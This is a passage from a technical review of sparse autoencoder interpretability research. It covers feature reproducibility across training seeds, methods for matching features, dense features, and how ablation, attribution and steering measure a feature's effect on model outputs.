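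The model was the same in both cases, so it contained the refusal direction whichever text the SAE was trained on. The saving formula from the previous section, p(s − λ/2)², may explain why the SAE trained on web text did not learn a refusal feature. Web text rarely calls for a refusal, so p is close to zero and such a feature hardly reduces the loss. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially if the related behaviour is rare in the SAE's training text.

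The amount of training text also matters, though the usual scores don't show it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, kept the rest of the training setup fixed, and compared the results with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. Probing scores hardly changed, and more data did not reliably reduce absorption or improve feature descriptions.

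The features themselves changed far more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the reference SAE and counted the pairs that matched strictly. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. So an SAE trained on 5 million tokens can reconstruct activations about as well as one trained on a hundred times as many, even though their features are almost entirely different.

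A match rate of 29% is hard to interpret alone, because two SAEs trained on the same data also learn partly different features. The overlap between seeds can be as low as 30%, as the next part describes, although that experiment used different models and SAEs from those Ghosh and colleagues used. Some of the mismatch they measured may therefore come from the training run.

They also trained SAEs on different samples of activations. One method kept a random sample and the other kept activations far apart from one another, which favoured those with unusually large norms. The diverse sample gave features with higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but random sampling gave better reconstruction and better results on most intervention tests.

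Ghosh and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that training comes close to the best possible loss and only one dictionary, apart from the order of its features, achieves that loss. More data doesn't guarantee either condition. The previous section gave reasons to doubt both, and experiments with random seeds test them together.

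### The random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both had 32,768 features, and only their random starting weights differed. To compare the features, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

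SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Wider dictionaries and a larger k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as seeds were added, so some features might stay unique however many SAEs one trained.

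Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. So any single SAE misses features that another run would have found, and a feature with a good description may not appear in a second run.

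Some features recur across training runs much more reliably than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a k of 64. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other 95 runs, where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. Around 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

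Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features, and were less likely to mention phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely changed explained variance or the model's next-token predictions, whereas removing the stable ones worsened both much more. Stable features also tend to be stronger when active, so the test doesn't establish that an unstable direction has less causal influence than a stable one of the same strength.

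Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features come from crowded low-dimensional regions of activation space. They built artificial data from 100 underlying features, of which 80 had generic directions in 32 dimensions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in a plane are so close together that an SAE can cover the plane with many different sets of directions at about the same loss, and the seed determines which set it learns.

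In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run lay in a region that also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. But the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the total, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction. The plane explanation is plausible for some unstable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it covers all of them.

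The SAE's design also affects agreement between runs. These are results from the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. But on GPT-2, separate TopK runs learned matching features less often than ReLU or JumpReLU runs did at a similar L0.

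ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst, so stability doesn't show that a feature is correct. Shrinkage and absorption lower the loss, so they can cause the same errors in every run. Agreement between seeds rules out chance as the source of a feature, but the feature can still be a side effect of the loss.

Unlike interpretability scores, however, stability across training runs does distinguish trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received good descriptions, but the share of stable features fell sharply. This is a little surprising, since one might expect different runs to find the same single-token features. The runs may have covered different tokens, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features.

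Researchers can make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started new SAEs from the features that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, with fewer unstable features. Some of the pooled features drifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead trained SAEs on text that the language model generated. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this also improved agreement between seeds.

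### What counts as the same feature

All these percentages depend on how researchers decide that two features match. Most studies compare decoder directions, but two features can have the same decoder direction and never be active on the same token, as the previous section noted. Suvorikova and colleagues also proved that two features can be active on exactly the same tokens, at proportional strengths, and have decoder directions at right angles.

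A researcher who plans to intervene on a feature cares about a third kind of similarity, which is whether ablating one feature changes the output in the same way as ablating the other. If we treat the rest of the model as linear, with a matrix J that turns a change in the activation into a change in the output, then

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Here dⱼ and dₖ are the two decoder directions, and activation similarity is 1 if the features' strengths are proportional on every token and 0 if they are never active together. Causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, however similar the decoder directions are. Features with very different decoder directions can have the same effect if J maps both directions to the same change in the output.

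One-to-one pairing also works poorly when one SAE splits a feature that another keeps whole. Suppose that one SAE has a "dog" feature and the other has a "large dog" feature, with 70% of the activity, and a "small dog" feature, with 30%. Only one of the two smaller features can be paired with "dog". Suvorikova and colleagues instead used optimal transport, which can divide a feature's weight among several others. Each feature gets a weight proportional to its average squared strength, and two features are treated as farther apart the less similar their activity. The method then moves the weight from one SAE's features to the other's in the way that minimizes the total of weight multiplied by distance. In the example, 70% of the "dog" feature's weight would go to "large dog" and 30% to "small dog".

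The method measures how closely features match. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two features from different seeds were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. The two features can therefore count as the same or different depending on the direction of comparison.

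The method used to match features can also change the conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues asked whether SAEs with different seeds disagreed more on stories about families than on stories about animals. Using weighted transport, they found a clear difference, with an estimate 15 standard errors from zero. When they counted every feature equally, the estimate was only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and with the Hungarian algorithm it was 1.1. These methods measure different quantities, so the results don't show which method is better. In three larger models, with ten seeds each, they found no clear difference between topics even with the weighted method.

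Rare and weak features accounted for much of the disagreement. The features that made up the last 10% of total activity contributed 28–40% of the transport cost. This fits the finding that unstable features in GPT-2 are rarer and weaker than stable ones.

The most direct way to test matches between features is to compare the effects of ablating them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did this with SAEs for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from the first feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li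 shuffled the matches.

Li found that a cheaper calculation predicts the result of this test almost perfectly. It compares what the two features add to the activation and doesn't need to run any later layers. The squared difference, relative to the squared size of the first feature's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the second feature's overall strength divided by the first's. When Li predicted a pass for values up to 0.25, the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. The test is on image models, but the formula holds for any SAE whose decoder directions have length one.

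It also suggests that the usual threshold for a match is too loose for causal work. If two features have a decoder cosine of 0.7 and are active on exactly the same tokens, the value is 0.51 even with the most favourable relative strength, about twice Li's limit of 0.25. To get below that limit, c × ρ must be at least 0.87. A count of "shared" features at a cosine of 0.7 therefore includes pairs that add noticeably different vectors to the activation.

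High cosines can also mislead when two SAEs start from the same random seed. If decoder directions barely move during training, the SAEs will look alike whatever they learned. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma 2 models, began from the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers in this collection, and the shared seed may partly explain its success.

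Changing the language model's seed raises a similar puzzle. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m with different random seeds. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always guessing the average. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, explained variance returned to within 2.5 percentage points of its original level. We would expect this if the models hold similar information along different axes, which the architecture allows.

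But before the rotation, 98% of the decoder directions already had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine above 0.5. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave almost no such matches. If the SAEs started from the same random initialization, that would explain the matches, though other explanations are possible. Either way, the matching decoder directions did not correctly predict whether the SAE would work on the other model.

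Comparing features by when they are active avoids the problem of different axes. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models whose activity was correlated on the same text. The paired features had more similar geometric arrangements than randomly paired ones, for instance between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. However, the researchers first discarded pairs that were mostly active on punctuation or shared no top tokens, so the result applies only to the remaining pairs. The comparison also doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the models or the data, since models trained on similar text may arrange concepts similarly because of that text.

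### Features that are almost always active

Some SAE features are active on 10–50% of tokens, although SAEs are designed to find rarely active features, so these dense features could be training artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took the features active on more than 10% of tokens from an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, deleted the subspace spanned by those features' directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense features formed. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features formed again. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

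If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of its input, they should have reappeared after the deletion. They did not, so they come from the activations. Activations depend on both the model and the text, so this doesn't settle which of the two is the source. The result is also stronger evidence about the subspace than about the individual features, because an SAE could divide the same subspace differently in another run. Many dense features belong to the opposite pairs described in the previous section.

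Sun and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses some of these directions. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, which a model might well need on every token. Others are partly aligned with directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. For about 40% of the dense features in layer 25, more than a fifth of the encoder direction's length lies along ten of these directions. Ablating one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident. The effect shrank a great deal when the researchers held fixed the scale that normalisation applies to the activation, so the pair seems to control confidence by changing that scale.

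Another group of dense features is harder to assign fixed meanings to. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering along such pairs pushed the model's continuation towards whichever topic the feature had tracked in that text. A second language model judged which feature the continuations matched. Its judgment was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that these features represent some general property that is hard to describe. But if the direction stores whatever topic is current, the SAE has found something the model uses that no single description will fit.

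## How is a feature's effect on the output measured, and how large is it?

To measure a feature's causal effect, researchers pick a number m that summarises the model's output, change the feature, rerun the remaining layers and record how much m changes. Often m is the logit of one token, or the difference between two tokens' logits. To track the whole output, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

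### Ablation and steering

Suppose a feature has strength f on a token and decoder direction d. An intervention gives the feature a new strength τ by replacing the activation x with

x′ = x + (τ − f)d

Ablation sets τ to zero, so the feature's effect is m(x) − m(x − fd). Steering usually sets τ above f and can also activate an inactive feature.

Zero ablation, which sets a feature's strength to zero, can give the later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. If a dense feature has a strength of about 5 on almost every token, setting it to zero may change the output a lot for that reason alone. Mean ablation, which sets the feature to its average strength, would change almost nothing in this case. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the output depends on the feature being there at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the feature's strength varies between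 tokens.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) used a more targeted replacement. They took pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and ran the model on the first text while giving a feature the strength it has on the second. Here m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for the topic of schools should have about the same strength on both texts, so the replacement barely changes it. Only features whose strength differs between singular and plural can change m much.

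### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablating features one at a time is slow. A text of 128 tokens with 100 active features on each would need 12,800 separate runs. Attribution replaces them with an estimate based on the slope of m:

m(x) − m(x − fd) ≈ f × (d · ∇m(x))

Each entry of the gradient ∇m(x) is the rate at which m changes with the corresponding entry of the activation. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every token, and each feature then requires only a dot product. If the feature's strength is set to τ instead of zero, f − τ replaces f. In either case, attribution is the gradient multiplied by the change in activation.

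The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the original activation and the edited one. Suppose a feature's activation is z = 4 and the output is min(z, 1). The gradient at z = 4 is 0, so attribution estimates an effect of 0, but ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − z), to argue against plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the whole path from a baseline strength z₀ to z:

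integrated gradient = (z − z₀) × ∫₀¹ m′(z₀ + t(z − z₀)) dt

As z goes from 0 to 4, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is ¼, and 4 × ¼ = 1, which matches the ablation. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few steps. Marks and colleagues used ten, which here would sample z = 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at three of the ten points, so the estimate is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

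When only one feature moves along the path, the exact integral equals the effect of ablating that feature. Integrated gradients saves compute by moving several features together, and a feature's integral can then differ from the effect of ablating it.

| Output | Strengths | Ablation | Gradient × strength | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(z, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(z − 3) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
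| min(z₁, z₂) | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| min(z₁ + z₂, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

When the output needs both features, as with min(z₁, z₂), ablating either one removes the whole output, so each gets full credit. When either feature is enough, as with min(z₁ + z₂, 1), ablating just one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Integrated gradients always add up to the total change in the output, which is called completeness. But Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave the property that name, concede that it is hard to rule out a rival method from economics that would split the credit for min(z₁, z₂) equally. So when features interact, a feature's influence has no single correct value.

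The approximation errors also matter in real models. Marks and colleagues found that in Pythia-70M, plain attribution was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate.

### Carrying the reconstruction error along

If a researcher removes a feature from the SAE's reconstruction and compares the output with that of the original run, the measured effect can include the effect of the reconstruction error. In the worked example from the first section, a TopK SAE rebuilt the activation (3.5, 4, 2) as 5.3 × A + 2 × B. The error was (0.32, −0.24, 0), which is 0.4 times the direction C. Suppose the output is whatever the activation contains along C. Feature A is at right angles to C, so removing it should have no effect. But when the researcher runs the model on the reconstruction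 without A, the output is 0, compared with 0.4 in the original run. The output would also be 0 if the researcher removed B instead, or removed nothing, because the reconstruction contains nothing along C.

One way to avoid this is to add the error back after removing the feature, which is the same as subtracting fd from the original activation. Another is to compare reconstructions with and without the feature. The first method measures the feature's effect in the model as it normally runs, while the second measures it in a model already running on a slightly wrong activation. The results can differ because later layers are not linear. Hoang and colleagues used the first method to test whether features matter for a task, and the second to study the shape of their effects.

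The reconstruction error is often too large to ignore. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They treated it as a unit alongside the features, with its own attribution. When they removed the residual-stream errors, the model's performance collapsed, and no set of features could fully restore it. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The SAEs were therefore missing something in the residual stream that the model uses.

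### Choosing a direction for comparison

Comparing a feature's effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction can be too lenient a test. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and later layers tend to respond more to changes along the directions in which activations normally vary.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 small along various directions, on about 2 million tokens, and measured the resulting KL divergence in the model's output. The longest push was 101, compared with a typical distance of about 82 between two activations. An earlier experiment had pushed each activation towards another activation, either a real one or a synthetic one with the right mean and covariance. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so the push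 partly erases the original. For a fairer control, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two synthetic activations, neither derived from the original.

This control had a larger effect than random directions and a smaller one than pushes that partly erased the activation. Comparisons with it weakened two earlier findings. Researchers had called SAE reconstruction errors pathological because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random push of the same length. Compared with the new control, the errors generally had ordinary effects, though this varied by layer. GPT-2 had seemed especially sensitive to pushes towards real activations, but real and synthetic activations gave nearly the same result when the pushes did not erase part of the original activation.

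Lee and Heimersheim then pushed the model's activations along the decoder directions of SAE features that were not active in the text. The features of every SAE had more effect than random directions. Compared with the fairer control, features from some SAEs had more effect and features from others had less. Features from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects, and this held for each of the three training methods they compared, two of which used effects on the model's output. These larger effects don't establish that low-L0 features are more accurate, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too low an L0 learns mixtures of features, and a mixture may well change the output more than a pure feature.

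The size of the push matters as well as its direction. GPT-2's output barely changed for short pushes and then changed steadily for longer ones. A gradient taken at the original activation measures the slope of that flat region, so it can miss an effect that a larger push would reveal, as in the min(z, 1) example. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes activations assembled from SAE features to match the statistics of real ones. These synthetic activations lacked the flat regions around real activations, so how features combine in a real activation seems to matter too.

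Even a measured effect of exactly zero can be an artefact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network in which the feature that best matched a known quantity pointed in the opposite direction. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, and a final ReLU clipped the output to zero, so the measured effect was 0.0.

Another control is a second SAE feature active at the same place. Liu and Deng ablated features whose decoder directions point at a coherent cluster of tokens, using the prompt on which each feature was strongest. They paired each one with a feature of matched size, from the same layer and position, that had no such cluster. They then measured the change in the logit of the token most associated with the feature. Across 16 sets of pairs, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

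A logit change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by more than a thousand, so some of these effects are very large. But the experiment favoured the coherent features. They were selected because they point at particular tokens, and the effect was measured on one of those tokens, using the prompt most likely to show it. A control feature might have had a large effect on something the experiment didn't measure.

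### Which active features matter?

Researchers often assume that the most active features on a text are the most important ones. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) tests this using GradSAE, which multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation, averages over the prompt's tokens and keeps the features that support the answer. The paper compares this ranking with one based on average activation alone.

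The test used questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly about short passages, and an SAE for layer 9 with 131,000 features. The researchers removed the features that each method ranked highest, then counted how many answers still matched exactly.

| Features removed | Ranked by strength | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
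| Top 51, on average | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Bottom 51, on average | 98.4% | 98.2% |

The two top-51 lists shared only 18% of their features. The gap between the methods widened with depth. In layer 31, removing the features ranked highest by strength left 69.5% of answers intact, while removing GradSAE's top features left 6.5%.

One reason may be that a feature's strength mostly reflects the passage. Two questions about the same passage shared 90% of their top features when features were ranked by strength, and 50% when ranked by GradSAE. A feature for the passage's topic can be strong whatever the question is, and have little to do with the answer.

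Shu and colleagues passed only the reconstruction to later layers and left out the reconstruction error. This omission probably doesn't explain the damage, since all the answers survived when they removed a single unimportant feature in the same setup. A bigger limitation is that GradSAE ranks features using the gradient of the same answer that the test scores. The results show that attribution predicts the effects of ablation well enough to be useful, but not that the same features matter for other questions.

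Features that could destroy an answer were poor at producing a different one. The researchers replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage, hoping to get the second question's answer. With ten features, this worked 8.0% of the time when the features were ranked by GradSAE and 4.6% when they were ranked by strength. It worked less often with more features.

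### Features that track the input and features that drive the output

Some features mainly detect what is in the text, while others mainly push the model towards certain words. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both roles in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They used the logit lens, multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, to find the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20.

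For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and added ten times the strength of the most active feature to the feature being tested. They then found whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranked highest and calculated

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P after the push minus P before it. Computing it requires no examples of the concept. It takes only one run of the model, because P is close to zero before the push.

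The researchers scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in the layers between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Strong steering with it made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, and steering with it produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

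Features with high output scores also steered better. Arad and colleagues counted how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in steered text. The average was 0.5–0.6 tokens per text for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. This result is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether intervening on the feature promotes the same tokens. Filtering by output score still helped within late layers alone, so it does more than select features from the right layers.

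AxBench is a better test. It uses a language model to judge whether steered text contains a concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. SAE features steered poorly in its original results. Arad and colleagues reported a two- to threefold improvement after filtering, but much of that came from rerunning the benchmark. In layer 20, the original score was 0.19, their unfiltered score was 0.29 and their best filtered score was 0.55. In layer 31, the figures were 0.14, 0.39 and 0.47. The filter itself therefore raised the score by about 90% in layer 20 and 20% in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out the concepts whose features failed, so it is hard to compare with methods scored on the full benchmark. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

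A feature with a low output score may still have causal influence. The score measures only whether steering with the feature promotes the tokens its decoder direction points at, and a feature in a middle layer may instead change the output through later features. How researchers choose features clearly matters for steering, though. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features that correlate most strongly with a behaviour were not the best ones to steer with. Features whose directions were close to a probe direction for the behaviour tended to work about equally well, which suggests that ranking by correlation misses useful features created by splitting.

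### The effect of deleting single-word features

Cho and colleagues deleted single-word features by subtracting fd from the original activation, which left the reconstruction error in place. They averaged the change in the word's logit over every position where the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and compared it with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength. Deleting a single-word feature lowered the word's logit in most layers.

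The typical effect was small. For nouns, which made up about half of the features, the average change in the logit was −0.06, which lowers the word's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. The average change was −0.22 for words like "the" and "of" and −0.52 for numbers. In Gemma-2-2B with one family of SAEs, the average effect grew from −0.02 in the first quarter of layers to −0.26 in the last. These effects are far smaller than those found by Liu and Deng, who used only each feature's strongest prompt.

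The effects may also have been small because Cho and colleagues measured the logit of the feature's own word as the next token. After "cat", the next word is rarely "cat", so a feature that helps the model predict what follows "cat" could be important and still score close to zero.

Another concern is that the test overstates how much the model uses these features. The researchers found them by looking for decoder directions that resemble a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. Deleting such a direction might lower the word's logit whether or not the model uses the feature. To check this, they compared the features with others that resembled a word's embedding equally well, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine combinations of model, SAE and layer.

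With LlamaScope SAEs, the word almost always kept roughly its old rank after the deletion, but with the SAEs on the Gemma 2 models it did so only 62–71% of the time. The researchers measured this rank in the same layer as the deletion, so it does not reflect repairs by later layers. When the word kept its rank, other directions in the same activation must still have been carrying it. The difference between the SAEs may mean that LlamaScope spreads a word over several features, although the language models were also different.

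Within one model, deleting features from BatchTopK SAEs had larger effects than deleting features from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on the same words. But when the researchers compared two SAEs in that model that differed only in their activation function, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK ones. Some other difference in training, such as the text or the dictionary width, must therefore explain at least part of the gap between the BatchTopK and Gemma Scope SAEs.

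### Can features that predict mistakes correct them?

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then tested whether changing those features would correct the answers. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of questions on subjects from common sense to medicine. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

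Feature strengths at the end of the prompt predicted errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, a classifier trained on these strengths picked out the wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But many of the useful features tracked superficial properties, such as whether the correct answer was labelled A or how the prompt was laid out. The researchers varied the layout and the order of the answers, and discarded features that depended heavily on either or on the topic. Of about 81,000 candidates, 2,205 passed this and other checks.

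They kept the best 300 and narrowed them down with direct logit attribution, a simple estimate that ignores all later layers:

f × d · (u_correct − u_wrong)

Here u_correct and u_wrong are the unembedding directions of the two answer letters. The estimate is positive if the feature pushes directly towards the correct answer. For each of the 55 remaining features, the researchers set its strength to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations.

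Changing the selected features on the tokens of the question or the answer options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. Changing the selected features corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, and changing the random ones corrected 0.06%. Both differences were statistically significant. In more than 41,000 interventions, changing the selected features turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 35 wrong answers into right ones.

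After the researchers adjusted for the size of each edit, the difference in margin between selected and random features remained clear only on the answer options. On the last token of the prompt, random features moved the margin more than the selected ones did. Raising a feature further steadily increased its effect in only 52% of cases. The direction of an effect could also change when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers.

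HalluSAE, a rival method for finding features linked to false answers, produced much bigger effects. Changing its features on the last token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as changing random features there. But this did not correct significantly more answers, and 95.5% of the features failed the check for superficial properties. They were also far denser, with a typical feature active in 58% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for the selected and random features. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the logits even if it has little to do with why the answer was wrong.

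### One feature, many effects

Hoang and colleagues measured how consistent a feature's effects are with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For each context c in which a feature is active, they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how every logit changed:

Δ(c) = logits(x̂ − fd) − logits(x̂)

This gives one list of logit changes, Δ, for each context. The edit always lies along d, so any variation in the direction of Δ across contexts comes from the later layers. To measure consistency, the researchers scaled each list to length one and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. A score near 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction each time.

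A low score can have several causes. Suppose a feature pushes the logits one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in two others. Of the six pairs, two have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the score is −⅓, even though all four effects lie on one line. The method therefore checks first for a single direction, then for opposite directions on one line, then for a few separate directions, and then for a pattern confined to a few dimensions. If it finds none of these, it labels the cloud diffuse or leaves it unlabeled.

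The researchers applied this to three 65,000-feature SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of features came from a search for features that control which country the model assigns to a city. The table covers those with a measurable effect in at least eight contexts.

| Pattern of effects | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite directions on one line | 12 | 0 | 2 |
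| A few separate directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Pattern in a few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No label | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 25 of 10,632 features, about 0.2%, affected the output in one consistent direction. This makes some sense, since removing even a feature that clearly represents France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another.

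The second group consisted of features active in at least 90% of examples from tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule. Their effects were even less consistent: only 3 of 239 had effects along one direction, and another 3 had effects within a few dimensions. But deleting them in sets could sharply reduce accuracy. In a task that assigns labels to lists of words, deleting nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while deleting nine control features with similar frequency and strength left it at 94% on average. Deleting one ReLU set lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, but in all 12 tests, deleting the chosen features did more damage than deleting the controls.

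A feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. So a feature can be essential to a computation without having a fixed effect on the output. Steering with such a feature would have to take the prompt into account, because adding its direction to an activation will not reliably produce any particular word.

The counts depend on strict cut-offs and come from one layer of one small model. The method compares changes in all the logits at once, so many small, inconsistent shifts can outweigh a large, consistent one. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 vocabulary tokens. Suppose removing a feature always lowers one token's logit by 1 and shifts every other logit by about 0.01, varying independently between contexts. The small shifts would have a combined squared length of about 26, compared with 1 for the consistent change, so the average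 cosine would be only about 0.04. The feature would count as inconsistent even though its effect on that one token never varied.

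## How is downstream connectivity measured, and what does it predict?

A feature may feed the same later features in every prompt even if removing it shifts the logits differently each time, because its effect on those later features depends on the rest of the text. Researchers look for such links by comparing the direction one feature writes with the directions later features read.

### Virtual weights

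The virtual weight from a feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of s's decoder direction and t's encoder direction:

Vₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

In the first section's worked example, feature A writes along (0.6, 0.8, 0). A later feature that reads along (0, 1, 0) has a virtual weight of 0.8 with A, and this weight is the same for every text. If A is active at strength 5.3, it adds 5.3 × 0.8 = 4.24 to the later feature's raw score. Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder directions for all the layers between the two features before computing the virtual weight.

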